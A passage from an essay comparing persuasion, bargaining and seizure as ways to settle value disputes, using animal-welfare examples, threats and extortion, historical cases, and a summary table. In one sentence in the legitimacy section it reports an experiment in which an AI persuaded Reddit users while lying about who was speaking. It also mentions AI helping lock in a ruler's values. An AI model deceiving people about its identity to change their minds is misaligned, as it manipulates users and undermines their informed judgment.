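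Some people would still rather fight. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. With 100 units of material, she could make a brain worth 10,000, so an even chance of getting everything is worth 5,000 to her, while half the material for certain is worth only 2,500. Others refuse to sell what they hold sacred, and offering them money can make them less willing to compromise. The advocate would probably feel this way about a payment for each hen she allowed a farmer to kill.

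A bargain also reflects the power of those who make it. Tomasik accepts that compromises roughly follow each side's chance of winning a fight, and sees no way to avoid this. Someone may therefore benefit from a bargain without good reason to think it fair. The enslaved people of the British West Indies had no part in the deal that compensated their owners. Hens cannot bargain, so they get only what people who care about them are willing to pay for.

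### How persuasion improves a bargain

Converts give a movement more to bargain with. In an invented example, a country of 60 million people eats 10 billion eggs a year, and keeping hens out of cages adds 2p to the cost of each egg. Ending cages therefore costs £200 million a year. If 10% of the population cares enough to pay the whole cost, each of those six million people pays about £33 a year. If persuasion doubles their number, each pays about £17. People who are only half convinced also help, because they will accept less compensation for giving up cages.

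Whether to accept a deal also depends on the movement's prospects. Tomasik compares a growing movement to a young company that must decide whether to sell now or wait for a better price, and he would not want campaigners for wild animals to settle too early for too little. But waiting can also backfire. The discount website Groupon refused a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and by 2012 it was worth less than that. If the advocate expects her movement to grow, she may do better to accept a deal that both sides must renew in ten years than to fix the terms for good or hold out for a complete ban.

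Bargaining can also reduce wasteful persuasion. In 2008 Toby Ord suggested that charities on opposite sides of disputes such as gun control could take some of the money they would spend offsetting each other and give it to a cause both support. If the advocate and the farmers' association each planned to spend £1 million on misleading advertisements, they could put the £2 million into research on poultry disease instead. Tomasik would keep honest debate, because people open to persuasion benefit from hearing good arguments even if the two sides win equal numbers of converts.

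### How threats spoil bargaining

In the earlier example of someone who threatens to mistreat animals unless the advocate pays, she loses by giving in, and the animals may suffer if she refuses. A threat differs from an offer because the person making it creates the harm he proposes to remove. A farmer who already uses cages and asks for help paying to replace them is making an offer, but one who builds new cages only to be paid to remove them is making a threat. The two can be hard to tell apart, and a fund that pays farmers to give up cages may encourage others to install them.

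Even rare threats can outweigh the gains from trade. Suppose the advocate is one of the welfarists in Tomasik's example, so that compromise is worth 60 to her and fighting is worth 50. Suppose also that people who carry out threats use 2% of all resources to hurt animals, and that she thinks resources used this way do 20 times as much harm as the same resources could do good. Those threats reduce the value of compromise by 2 × 20 = 40 points, to 20, which is less than half of what she could expect from fighting.

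MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Laws against extortion help within one country, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether groups with very different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last. They say they have not studied the problem closely, and researchers publish little about it because discussing threats can make them more likely.

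Political arrangements can also prevent useful trades, even when nobody makes a threat. If a few people hold all the power, there may be nobody to bargain for the correct moral view. A majority can also ban something that matters little to it but a great deal to a minority. A constitution that protects minorities and spreads power therefore makes bargaining more useful, and it gives the losers of a public debate another chance to argue.

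### Legitimacy and robustness across the cases

Irish voters who opposed abortion lost a referendum in which they could campaign and vote, so they had some reason to accept the result. The Reddit users in the Zurich experiment had much less reason to accept how an AI had changed their minds, because it had lied about who was speaking. The Mormons of Utah fell between these cases, because an elected Congress passed the laws against polygamy, but Utah was then a territory and had no vote there. The sincere approval of the Mormons' descendants does not settle whether the pressure was legitimate, since an unjust government could also produce approval by controlling what children learn.

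The effects of persuasion can fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the AI's persuasive effect had faded within months. A bargain can last longer and still end suddenly. French Protestants had limited toleration under the Edict of Nantes from 1598 until 1685, when Louis XIV revoked it and thousands fled. The results of force vary the most. Soviet atheism declined after the state stopped supporting it, but the Christianity that Theodosius made compulsory lasted for many centuries. Someone whose values may be wrong should be more afraid that they will last once imposed than that they will fade, and AI that could lock in a ruler's values would make them more likely to last.

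| | Persuasion | Bargaining | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to accept the outcome | People could examine the reasons and reject them | Each party preferred the deal to no deal | Little, unless people later come to endorse it freely |
| People it may leave out | Those who cannot speak or reach an audience | Those with nothing to trade | Everyone outside the ruling group |
| Effect of a shift in power | Small if people sincerely hold the new view | The stronger side may demand new terms or withdraw | The outcome may collapse, unless a new generation has accepted it |
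| How people can correct a mistake | By reopening the debate | By renegotiating, most easily if the deal expires | Only if the rulers allow it or lose power |
| Whether success favours right values | Somewhat for facts, uncertain for basic values | No, but several views can each get part of what they want | No |
| Main danger | Manipulation | Threats and unequal power | Lock-in of a mistake |
| Example | Early Christianity before Constantine | Compensation for British slave owners | Soviet atheism |
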